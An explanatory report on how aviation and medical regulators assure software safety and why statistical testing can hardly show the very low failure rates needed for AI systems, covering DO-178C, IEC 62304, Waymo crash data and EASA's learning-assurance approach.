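Regulators accept DO-178C as a means of compliance but do not require it. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant that uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. An objective is something the developer has to show, for example that the code complies with its requirements, but the developer can propose how to show it.

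| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No safety effect | 0 | |
| D | Minor | 26 | Requirements for the software as a whole, and tests against them |
| C | Major | 62 | Detailed requirements, checks of the source code, statement coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Decision coverage, more checks of whether the design is testable and suits the computer |
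| A | Catastrophic | 71 | The strictest form of coverage, checks of compiled code that has no counterpart in the source code |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer writes high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and tests the finished program against them. From Level C upwards, the developer must also write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Level B adds seven objectives and Level A only two more. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, concludes that all the differences between Levels A and B are matters of confidence. The developer makes the same basic claim about the software at both levels but has to support it more thoroughly at Level A.

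Traceability links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose a system must warn the crew within one second if two height sensors disagree. The software team might compare the sensors every 50 milliseconds and raise a warning after ten disagreements in a row. A reviewer should be able to trace the requirement to specific lines of code and tests, and to trace any line of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it may do something that nobody asked for.

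The developer has to derive the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. Suppose the wing spoilers should rise only if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

- **Statement coverage (Level C and above):** Every statement must run at least once. A single test with both conditions true is enough here. The spoilers rise, as they should, and the test misses the mistake.
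- **Decision coverage (Level B and above):** Every decision must come out both true and false. The developer can add a test with both conditions false. The spoilers stay down, and the mistake still goes unnoticed.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC (Level A):** The tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This requires a test with the wheels on the ground but the throttle not at idle. The spoilers rise when they should not, which reveals the mistake.

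A decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Rushby points out that MC/DC, besides making testing thorough, exposes code the tests never reach and requirements that lack detail. The tests come from the requirements, so developers can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that coverage measures such as MC/DC reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights rather than on branches in the code.

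For some objectives, someone other than the item's developer must do the checking. Rapita Systems counts 33 of these at Level A, 21 at Level B and 8 at Level C, although other published counts are slightly lower. The checker can still work for the same company. Engineers who are approved by the FAA but employed by the companies also do much of the FAA's oversight. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but notes the counterargument that insiders may know the system better than an outsider could. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because many hazards come from interactions between systems. A software company therefore cannot get a program certified separately and then sell it for any aircraft.

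### Does more checking mean fewer failures?

The targets for failure conditions are probabilities, but the DO-178C objectives are about whether the software is correct. Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer, and answers with an idea from earlier researchers, the probability that a program is perfect. A perfect program would never cause a safety failure, however long it ran. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more checking can make it more likely. In simplified form:

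P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, so they set the first term to 1. They typically want enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second term to 1, and rely entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely. For Level A software to meet a target of one in a billion, the chance that it has any dangerous flaw would also have to be about one in a billion.

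Rushby doubts that the process is that good. By 2011, no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error, but software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several other incidents. From these, Rushby guesses that recent aircraft software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. If whole-aircraft testing had reduced the second term to 1 in 1,000, the development process would leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection. These are rough guesses about the previous edition, DO-178B, but they suggest Level A accounts for only part of aviation's good record. Rushby also credits experienced companies, slow change and careful accident investigation.

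Almost all the software failures that Rushby knew of came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. Like the Mars Polar Lander's software, these programs met their specifications. DO-178C is not designed to catch such mistakes by itself. Holloway and Graydon found that it depends on a separate safety process and on sound system requirements. They also found that it rarely explains why its objectives are sufficient, which makes it hard for a developer with a new technology to show that other evidence would be just as good.

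### Risk and benefit in medical devices

Rushby thinks a single standard suits passenger aircraft partly because they are much alike, whereas medical devices range from thermometers to pacemakers. Device makers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, last revised in 2019. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The maker identifies hazards, estimates their risks, reduces those that are too high and evaluates the remaining risk.

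Under ISO 14971, a medical-device maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must base them on a policy set by its top management that takes into account regulations, the state of the art and the known concerns of patients and others. Regulators can disagree with the criteria, and EU law requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk.

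Suppose software that reads scans raises 90 false alarms in 10,000 scans. The radiologist dismisses 60 of them, and the other 30 lead to unnecessary biopsies. If one biopsy in 100 causes a serious complication, the risk is 3 in 100,000 per scan. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the maker's own criteria. If it is too high, the maker should first try to change the design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings or training only as a last resort.

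If a device maker cannot practicably reduce a risk further, it may weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. If the software also finds eight tumours in those 10,000 scans that the radiologist would have missed, most people would probably accept an average of 0.3 serious complications. Under 25.1309, an aircraft maker cannot justify a hazardous failure condition with a probability of one in a million by showing that the function is useful. The rules differ partly because a patient may also be harmed by going without the device, while an airline passenger can usually fly safely on an aircraft without the new function.

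### Safety classes for medical software

Device makers have the same difficulty as aircraft makers in estimating how often software will fail. If a maker cannot estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 tells it to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate the risk. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, goes further. To assign a safety class, the maker assumes that the software will fail and considers whether anything outside it would keep the risk acceptable. The classes, as amended in 2015, are:

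| Class | If the software fails | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | It creates no hazard, or outside measures keep the risk acceptable | Planning, requirements and testing of the whole software system |
| B | The risk is unacceptable, but the worst harm is a non-serious injury | Also a documented architecture, checks of individual units and integration tests |
| C | The risk is unacceptable, and someone could die or be seriously injured | Also a detailed design for each unit and stricter checks |

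Under IEC 62304, software that controls a drug pump belongs in Class C if it could deliver a fatal dose. If a separate mechanical limiter makes a harmful dose practically impossible, the same software could be in Class A. The maker must treat the software as Class C until it has assigned a class. As in aviation, a higher class requires more development work but has no associated failure rate. The standard has no counterpart to DO-178C's coverage requirements, so even Class C is less prescriptive about testing than Level A.

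### The US legal tests

Following these standards helps a maker prepare its evidence, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies separate tests set by US law. One is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For safety, valid scientific evidence must show that the device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. For effectiveness, it must show that the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. The law does not define "unreasonable" or "significant" numerically, so the FDA has to judge what they mean for each kind of device.

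Many devices take an approval route with a different test, called substantial equivalence. The maker compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

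This test compares a new product with its predicate. Suppose the predicate finds 85 of every 100 tumours, and a new scan reader finds 86 with no more false alarms. The new product could pass without anyone deciding whether missing 14 tumours in 100 is acceptable. That is reasonable if hospital use has shown that the predicate works well, but any weakness in the evidence for the older product also weakens the case for the new one.

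### What 99.9% accuracy would mean

No single failure rate defines "safe enough" for all AI products. Medical requirements depend on the device, its benefit and the alternatives. Even in aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure applies to large aeroplanes, and FAA guidance for small ones has accepted one in a million for the lightest single-engined types. But the large-aeroplane targets still show how far an impressive accuracy score is from the failure rates engineers work with.

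Suppose an AI system gives the right answer 99.9% of the time and an aircraft uses it ten times an hour. It will make one error in 1,000 uses, or one every 100 hours. If every error led directly to a failure condition, the figures would compare as follows:

| Failure condition | Permitted frequency | How many times too frequent the errors are | Accuracy per use needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Once in 100,000 hours | 1,000 | 99.9999% |
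| Hazardous | Once in 10 million hours | 100,000 | 99.999999% |
| Catastrophic | Once in 1 billion hours | 10 million | 99.99999999% |

The FAA uses the word "error" for mistakes that people make in design, operation or maintenance, so a wrong answer from a trained model would more naturally count as a malfunction, which is a kind of failure. Many wrong answers would not lead to a failure condition, which is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or around it. That effect depends on the phase of flight, the weather and what the rest of the system does. For example, a wrong runway position that appears for a tenth of a second at high altitude may have no effect, but the same mistake could be catastrophic if it lasts for the final seconds before landing.

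If only one wrong answer in 1,000 led to a failure condition, the condition would occur once every 100,000 hours. That rate matches the figure for a major condition but is 100 times too high for a hazardous one. The applicant would need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, and could not simply assume that pilots will notice most of the mistakes. Even with that evidence, the software would need to meet the 62 objectives of Level C, or the applicant would need to offer the regulator an equally convincing alternative.

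## Can testing alone show that an AI system is reliable enough?

Testing the finished system instead of meeting the DO-178C objectives can support only modest reliability claims. A few thousand tests can support a failure rate of one in 1,000, but no feasible amount of testing can support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, even for ordinary software. Testing is harder still for machine learning, because tests are evidence of reliability only if they resemble real use, and nobody can list in advance everything the system will encounter.

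### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually choose n so that a system this bad would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system passes 3/p tests without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per test is at most p. This approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same rule applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant.

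| Claim | Failure-free testing needed | Time on one unit running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses | Depends on the length of a use |
| At most one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| At most one in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| At most one in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

A single failure during the test weakens the claim considerably. The upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0/n after n tests with no failures, 4.7/n with one failure, and 6.3/n with two. One failure in 3,000 uses therefore raises the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To allow for one failure and still make the original claim, the testers would have had to plan for about 4,700 uses. They can't keep testing until the figures improve, because an unreliable system can eventually pass by chance.

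The developer will normally want to fix whatever failed. But the repaired program is a new program and may contain a new fault, so strictly the count goes back to zero. The earlier tests still provide some evidence if the change was small and well understood, but engineers have to judge how much, because counting more tests cannot determine it.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. With 10,000 copies, three billion hours of testing would still take 34 years, and a manufacturer needs its certificate long before it has built that many aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software.

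They also considered a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Developers record how the time between failures lengthens as they repair faults, fit a curve and extend it into the future. The method can help when a program fails every few days. But checking that the curve still holds at one failure in a billion hours requires observing failures that rare, which takes as long as the test the curve was meant to replace.

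Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a stated degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the assessor begins with no opinion about the failure rate (every rate is equally plausible), and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is:

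P(survives s more hours) = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, but only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million. An assessor can therefore be strongly confident after any realistic test that the system will survive a billion hours only if they were nearly that confident before the test began.

Both papers argued that watching critical software run can show only so much about its reliability. They did not find that such software was unreliable, and they left open whether other kinds of evidence could make up for this limit.

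### Starting with evidence from development

One reply is that assessors rarely start with no opinion. They may know that experienced engineers wrote the software, traced every requirement and checked the code closely. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without overstating it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every starting opinion consistent with them, and adopts the one that gives the worst result.

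Suppose the assessor's only belief is that there is a probability θ that the software has no dangerous flaw. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After t hours without a failure, the chance of failure in the next hour is approximately:

(1 − θ) λ e^(−λt) / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−λt))

The worst value of λ is close to 1/t. Software that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and software that failed much less often would pose little danger in the next hour. When θ is close to 1, the worst case is about 0.37(1 − θ)/t.

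Prior confidence that the software is free of dangerous flaws can help a great deal. If that confidence, θ, is 90%, then after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of failure in the next hour is at most about one in 25,000. An assessor who started with no opinion would put it at about one in 1,000. But to reach one in a billion after 100,000 hours without failure, an assessor would need to be 99.97% sure before the test that the software had no dangerous flaws. Rushby's rough guess that Level A software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection would narrowly meet that requirement, but it is based on decades of service by conventionally written programs.

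Developers can hardly believe that a trained model is perfect, because they have already measured its mistakes on the test set. They could still argue that the surrounding system prevents any mistake from becoming dangerous, but that is a claim about the system, not the model. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from some confidence that a car's failure rate is below an engineering goal, rather than that the car is perfect. This is more realistic for machine learning, but the developer still has to justify that confidence with something other than the road tests.

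### Simulation and accelerated testing

Computers have made the number of test hours less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. If 10,000 simulators each run 100 times faster than real time, they complete three billion hours in 125 days. But the result depends on how accurately the simulators represent real conditions. If the programmers left out a kind of glare that affects the real camera, the system will never fail from it in simulation, however long the run.

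Accelerated testing concentrates on difficult conditions to learn more from each hour. Suppose one landing in 10,000 is on a wet runway with a low sun. If testers run 3,000 simulated landings in exactly those conditions without a failure, they have evidence that the failure rate there is at most one in 1,000. Those conditions would then account for at most one failure in 10 million landings overall. Supporting the same figure with landings chosen at random would take 30 million landings without a failure. The testers still need to cover the other conditions and correctly estimate how often each one occurs.

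Feng, Sun and colleagues took this much further in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around a self-driving car, discarded the uneventful stretches of driving, and corrected the results for how rare such moves are in real traffic. This made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speedup may well be enough for road vehicles, but the correction again depends on an accurate model of how people drive.

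Reliability engineers have long accelerated tests of physical parts, for example by heating them. Pan and colleagues adapt the idea to AI by increasing the rate of use, corrupting the inputs or making the surroundings harsher. Engineers can often calculate how much faster a physical part ages at a given temperature, but no comparable law relates a model's failures on deliberately distorted pictures to its failures on ordinary ones. These tests are therefore much better at finding faults than at estimating how often those faults will occur.

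### Independently written versions

If one program cannot achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours, two together might, as independent hardware parts do. If two separately written programs also failed independently, testers would only need to show that each fails no more than about once in 100,000 hours.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were good, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and eight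 versions failed together on two inputs.

The likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given the mathematics in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) now stand for the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Then:

P(two versions both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

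Two versions of a system can fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest, because the same inputs may be hard for both. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a separate 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and neither fails on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 uses, and both fail together once in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of one in a million obtained by assuming independence and multiplying the two failure rates. The second version is still worth having, since it reduces failures tenfold.

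Butler and Finelli saw that using two versions therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed. Testers have to test the versions as a pair to find out how often they fail together, and the 3/p rule applies to the pair just as it did to the single program. AI models may be even more alike than the students' programs, because developers often train them on overlapping data. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

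### Tests for a system that learned from data

The 3/p rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Engineers can reason about untested inputs to a conventional program with a complete specification, but for a trained model they have little evidence beyond the sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that small changes in the format of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases. If a test set contains only one format, its score may not hold for another format that a person would regard as the same question.

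Test cases are also less numerous than they look. The landing classifier's 600 pictures of a single approach all show the same runway in the same light. Statisticians correct for such clusters with a simple formula:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a cluster are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all correct or all wrong). A developer who records 1,000 approaches has 600,000 pictures. If ρ is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 2,000 independent pictures.

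Test data may not include the most dangerous conditions. Suppose a model fails half the time in a condition that occurs on one landing in 10,000, and never fails otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in 20,000. A test of 3,000 random landings has a 74% chance of not including that condition, in which case the model will get a perfect score. The test may be even more likely to miss such a condition if the developer collects all the data in summer, or at airports with new lights.

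Most trained models also make some errors during the test, so a developer usually has to estimate an error rate instead of relying on a clean run. One widely used tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent tests, it limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by ε or more:

P(difference ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To be 95% sure of an error rate to within 0.001, the developer sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for n:

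n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.8 million

The number is so large partly because the inequality allows for any error rate, even 50%. If the developer can show that the rate is close to one in 1,000, a more specific method gives the same margin with about 4,000 cases. Either way, the cases must be independent and correctly labelled. If the people labelling the pictures get one in 1,000 wrong, their mistakes could shift the measured error rate by as much as the whole margin.

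### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving taxis have produced the best evidence of this kind so far, because they have driven so many miles on real roads. Waymo, which operates the largest US fleet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on similar streets would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes, compared with about 180 for its cars (82% fewer), and in 58 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with three (95% fewer). Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

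Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government and that other researchers can check. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a US road safety institute, compared crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles.

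Deaths are much rarer than injuries. In the first half of 2026, the US rate was 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be expected to cause:

271.3 million × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8 deaths

The answer changes slightly with the fatality rate used. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 3.0 deaths. It also estimates a rate for each state in early 2026. Among the states where Waymo operates, these range from 0.96 in Georgia to 1.55 in Arizona. Weighting them by Waymo's mileage in each state gives about 3.5 deaths.

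With 2.8 deaths expected, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual 95% standard. Waymo's record does include deaths. In early 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died.

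Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give a 90% confidence interval for the true death rate of 0.13 to 2.3 per 100 million miles, or from about an eighth of the national rate to more than twice it. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets, and Waymo advises against using national averages for this reason. The rate also counts each death once, but a fatal collision between two cars goes on both cars' records, so human drivers would be expected to be involved in somewhat more than 2.8 deaths over this distance. In both of the known fatal crashes, other drivers hit the Waymo. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind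 in 48. An analyst could count only the deaths that Waymo's driving caused, but would then need the same figure for human drivers, which is hard to obtain.

More driving could show whether Waymo's death rate is below the national one. With two deaths so far, it would need to reach about 617 million miles in total without a third to show this at 95% confidence. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach the total in early 2028. This is feasible because the standard is much lower than in aviation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the rate for human drivers is about one death per 3.3 million hours, roughly 300 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

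Waymo's software keeps changing as its cars accumulate miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warns that this makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on older software. Waymo, which pools data across releases, replies that smaller samples would make the statistics weaker and that recent driving makes up most of the total. A release that stayed on the road for one month would cover about 17 million miles, in which human drivers would be expected to cause 0.17 deaths, so no single release could show much about deaths by itself. Pooling is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the last, but the pooled record cannot prove that.

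The record also does not cover every place the cars go, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. These incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them even if it had covered freeways.

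Waymo relies on a safety case, which is an assurance case for a claim about safety, as well as on its mileage. It uses the safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before the release goes on the road, and then uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

### Certifying a model by sampling

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems statistically, from samples of their behaviour. They complain that laws such as the EU's AI Act require risk to be acceptable without stating how much is acceptable or how to measure it. Under their scheme, an authority first publicly fixes the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variations the system must handle, ε. The developer then shows that the system's failure rate within that range is no higher than δ.

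For an image classifier, the second stage works roughly as follows:

1. The developer draws a sample of pictures that the model classifies correctly, such as pictures of pedestrians.
2. A program makes many slightly altered copies of each picture, with changes no larger than ε.
3. For each copy, it records the highest score that the model gives to any wrong label.
4. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), or can be transformed to do so, the program uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong label would win.
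5. It averages the results over all the pictures and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The test does not require the developer to reveal the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat it on a commercial product and might overturn the certificate. The first stage is useful whatever test follows it, because a public authority must decide how many failures are acceptable before anyone knows the test results.

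Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a car's emergency braking system. They set δ at one in a billion per hour of operation and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. They describe how the developer would test the pedestrian detector, but report no test data, sample size or measured failure rate. They call the study a proof of concept and say that full validation would require a deployed system.

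The sample size would be a serious obstacle. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can calculate it in advance for a target of one in a billion and 99% confidence, but they don't give the answer. Even if the measured failure rate were zero, Hoeffding's inequality would require:

n = ln(1 / 0.01) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures

At a million pictures a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The method also gives a probability of failure per altered picture, while the target is per hour, and a camera may take tens of thousands of pictures in an hour. The scheme would need a rule for converting one into the other, including how many pictures in a row the system must get wrong before the car misses a pedestrian.

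The bell curve is a weak basis for estimating such small probabilities. One in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the average. With 1,000 altered copies, the most extreme score will usually be only a little over three standard deviations away, so a good fit shows that the middle of the curve is right but doesn't test the far end. In tests on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where researchers could count the failures exactly, the method came within 1% of the true figure. In a test on text, it was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is a small error for an estimate of ordinary robustness but 1.7 million times larger than one in a billion.

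The sample includes only pictures that the model gets right at the start, so it leaves out some of the most important failures. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 in clear pictures could receive the same result as one that misses none. The certificate also does not cover inputs beyond ε, such as a kind of vehicle or weather that the authority did not think to include. Levy and Perl acknowledge this limit and add that random sampling may miss a narrow group of inputs on which the model fails badly.

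Modest targets require far fewer pictures. A margin of one in 100 at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 independent pictures. If the developer also tested the pictures that the model gets wrong, the scheme could suit a function for which a regulator would accept an error rate of a few per cent.

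## How does aviation approve machine learning, and how far does approval reach?

Aviation has started with machine learning functions that can tolerate some errors, such as advice that a pilot can ignore or a warning that supplements others. Even these functions are subject to software rules that assume a person wrote the program. European and US regulators agree on why those rules fall short, but not on what should fill the gap. Neither has an established way to approve a trained model whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

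### Why a trained model doesn't fit the software rules

DO-178C calls for traceability between requirements and code, which a trained model can't provide in the usual way. For example, a small neural network might use 128 brightness values from a picture to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its angle to that line. With layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons and two outputs, the network has about 2,300 parameters. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results, typically replacing a negative total with zero. An engineer can write a requirement for the two outputs, but nobody can say which weights fulfil it, because almost every weight affects both outputs.

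Structural coverage doesn't help either. A neural network performs the same multiplications for every picture. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every neuron therefore does some work on every input, and a single test can reach 100% coverage. A picture of a blank wall would satisfy the measure as well as a picture of a runway. If the step that replaces negative totals with zero counts as a decision, a few pictures would usually cover that too.

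In April 2021, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, published a statement of concerns about these problems. The statement, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), assesses whether existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware are compatible with machine learning. According to the committee's later summary, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the difficulty is that those standards expect people to write down what they know as requirements and to design software that other people can understand, while a trained model gets its design from data. The committee also worried about gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour, and how conventional systems should handle outputs with statistical uncertainty.

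Both regulators endorsed the diagnosis. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". DO-178C is still useful for the code that performs the multiplications, because that code is ordinary software and developers can check its timing, memory use and arithmetic. Those checks don't show whether the weights are any good.

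### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which adds checks on the data and the training to the existing checks on the code. EASA developed much of it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera-based flight systems, in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. The first project used landing guidance as its example, and the second used a system that detects other aircraft.

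Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests climb the right side, each compared with the requirements opposite. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W-shaped process, which adds a V for data and training. For a landing aid that uses a camera, it would run roughly as follows:

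1. Engineers set the model's requirements, including how accurate it must be and in which operational design domain.
2. Developers collect and label pictures, then divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose the measures of success, the kinds of model to try and the method for selecting one. They also set up the hardware and software for training.
4. They train several candidates on the training set, compare them on the validation set and keep the best.
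5. They run that one model on the test set, estimate how well it will do on new pictures, and pass its failures to the safety engineers.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy.
8. An independent check confirms that the developers used the data correctly and that the data matches the requirements.
9. Engineers test the complete system against its original requirements.

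Developers use a validation set to choose between models so that the test set can give a fair estimate of the chosen model's accuracy. Suppose a developer has 20 models that are all 99% accurate, and tests each on 1,000 pictures. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 99.6%, so a developer who picks that model and reports its score will overstate its accuracy. Cima and colleagues allow a developer to try several models on the test set only under careful control. They also correct the first project's report, whose wording could suggest that the test set was used to help choose the model.

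EASA's objectives for the data cover completeness, accuracy and correct labels. The developer must also document how it produced each version of the model, from the raw pictures to the final weights. This record partly replaces the missing link between requirements and code. If the landing aid misjudges a wet runway, investigators can check whether the training set contained any wet runways, but they still may not be able to tell why the model made that mistake.

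### Showing that the model will work on new inputs

EASA also asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a model could do on new inputs than on the ones its developers have already used. Mathematicians call this a generalisation bound. If training could have produced any of M different models, and the developer used n independent training pictures, a simple version is:

true error rate ≤ error rate in training + √(ln(M / δ) / (2n))

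Here δ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. This is Hoeffding's inequality again, with M added because a search through many models may find one that fits the training pictures by luck.

For the network with 2,300 parameters, suppose the computer stores each one as an 8-bit number, which can take 256 values. M is then 256 to the power of 2,300. With 180,000 training pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is 19 percentage points. Under this guarantee, a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on almost one new picture in five. With a million parameters, the margin is nearly 400 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

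A separate test set gives a much smaller margin. If the developer finalizes the model before looking at the test pictures, M is 1, and 26,000 independent pictures give a margin of about 0.8 percentage points. Tighter bounds exist, but Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* comes from a research project set up to recommend practical methods.

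Robustness tests cover small disturbances, such as camera noise, as well as unusual operating conditions. A model passes one such test if its answer stays the same when the picture becomes slightly darker, even if that answer was already wrong. Developers therefore have to measure accuracy and stability together.

EASA also wants people to be able to understand a model's outputs as well as their role requires. Engineers need enough detail to investigate faults, while pilots need to know how far to trust an output when they use it. For a model that analyses images, a developer might show which parts of a picture most influenced the result. EASA accepts that full insight into a model's logic may be impossible and expects additional safety measures in those cases.

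### Checking the model that actually flies

Developers train models on powerful computers, but an aircraft's computer has less memory and may use less precise numbers. If it stores weights in steps of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.7344. One such change has little effect, but the conversion changes most of the weights at once, and the model may then misclassify an image that it had narrowly classified correctly.

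EASA therefore asks the applicant to document every conversion and show that none of them makes the model worse. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE's committee takes a similar position. Engineers must compare the converted model with the trained one after integrating the converted model into the wider system or software, because they can't make the comparison by checking individual pieces of software and hardware. A maker that later changes the computer must analyse which evidence still holds.

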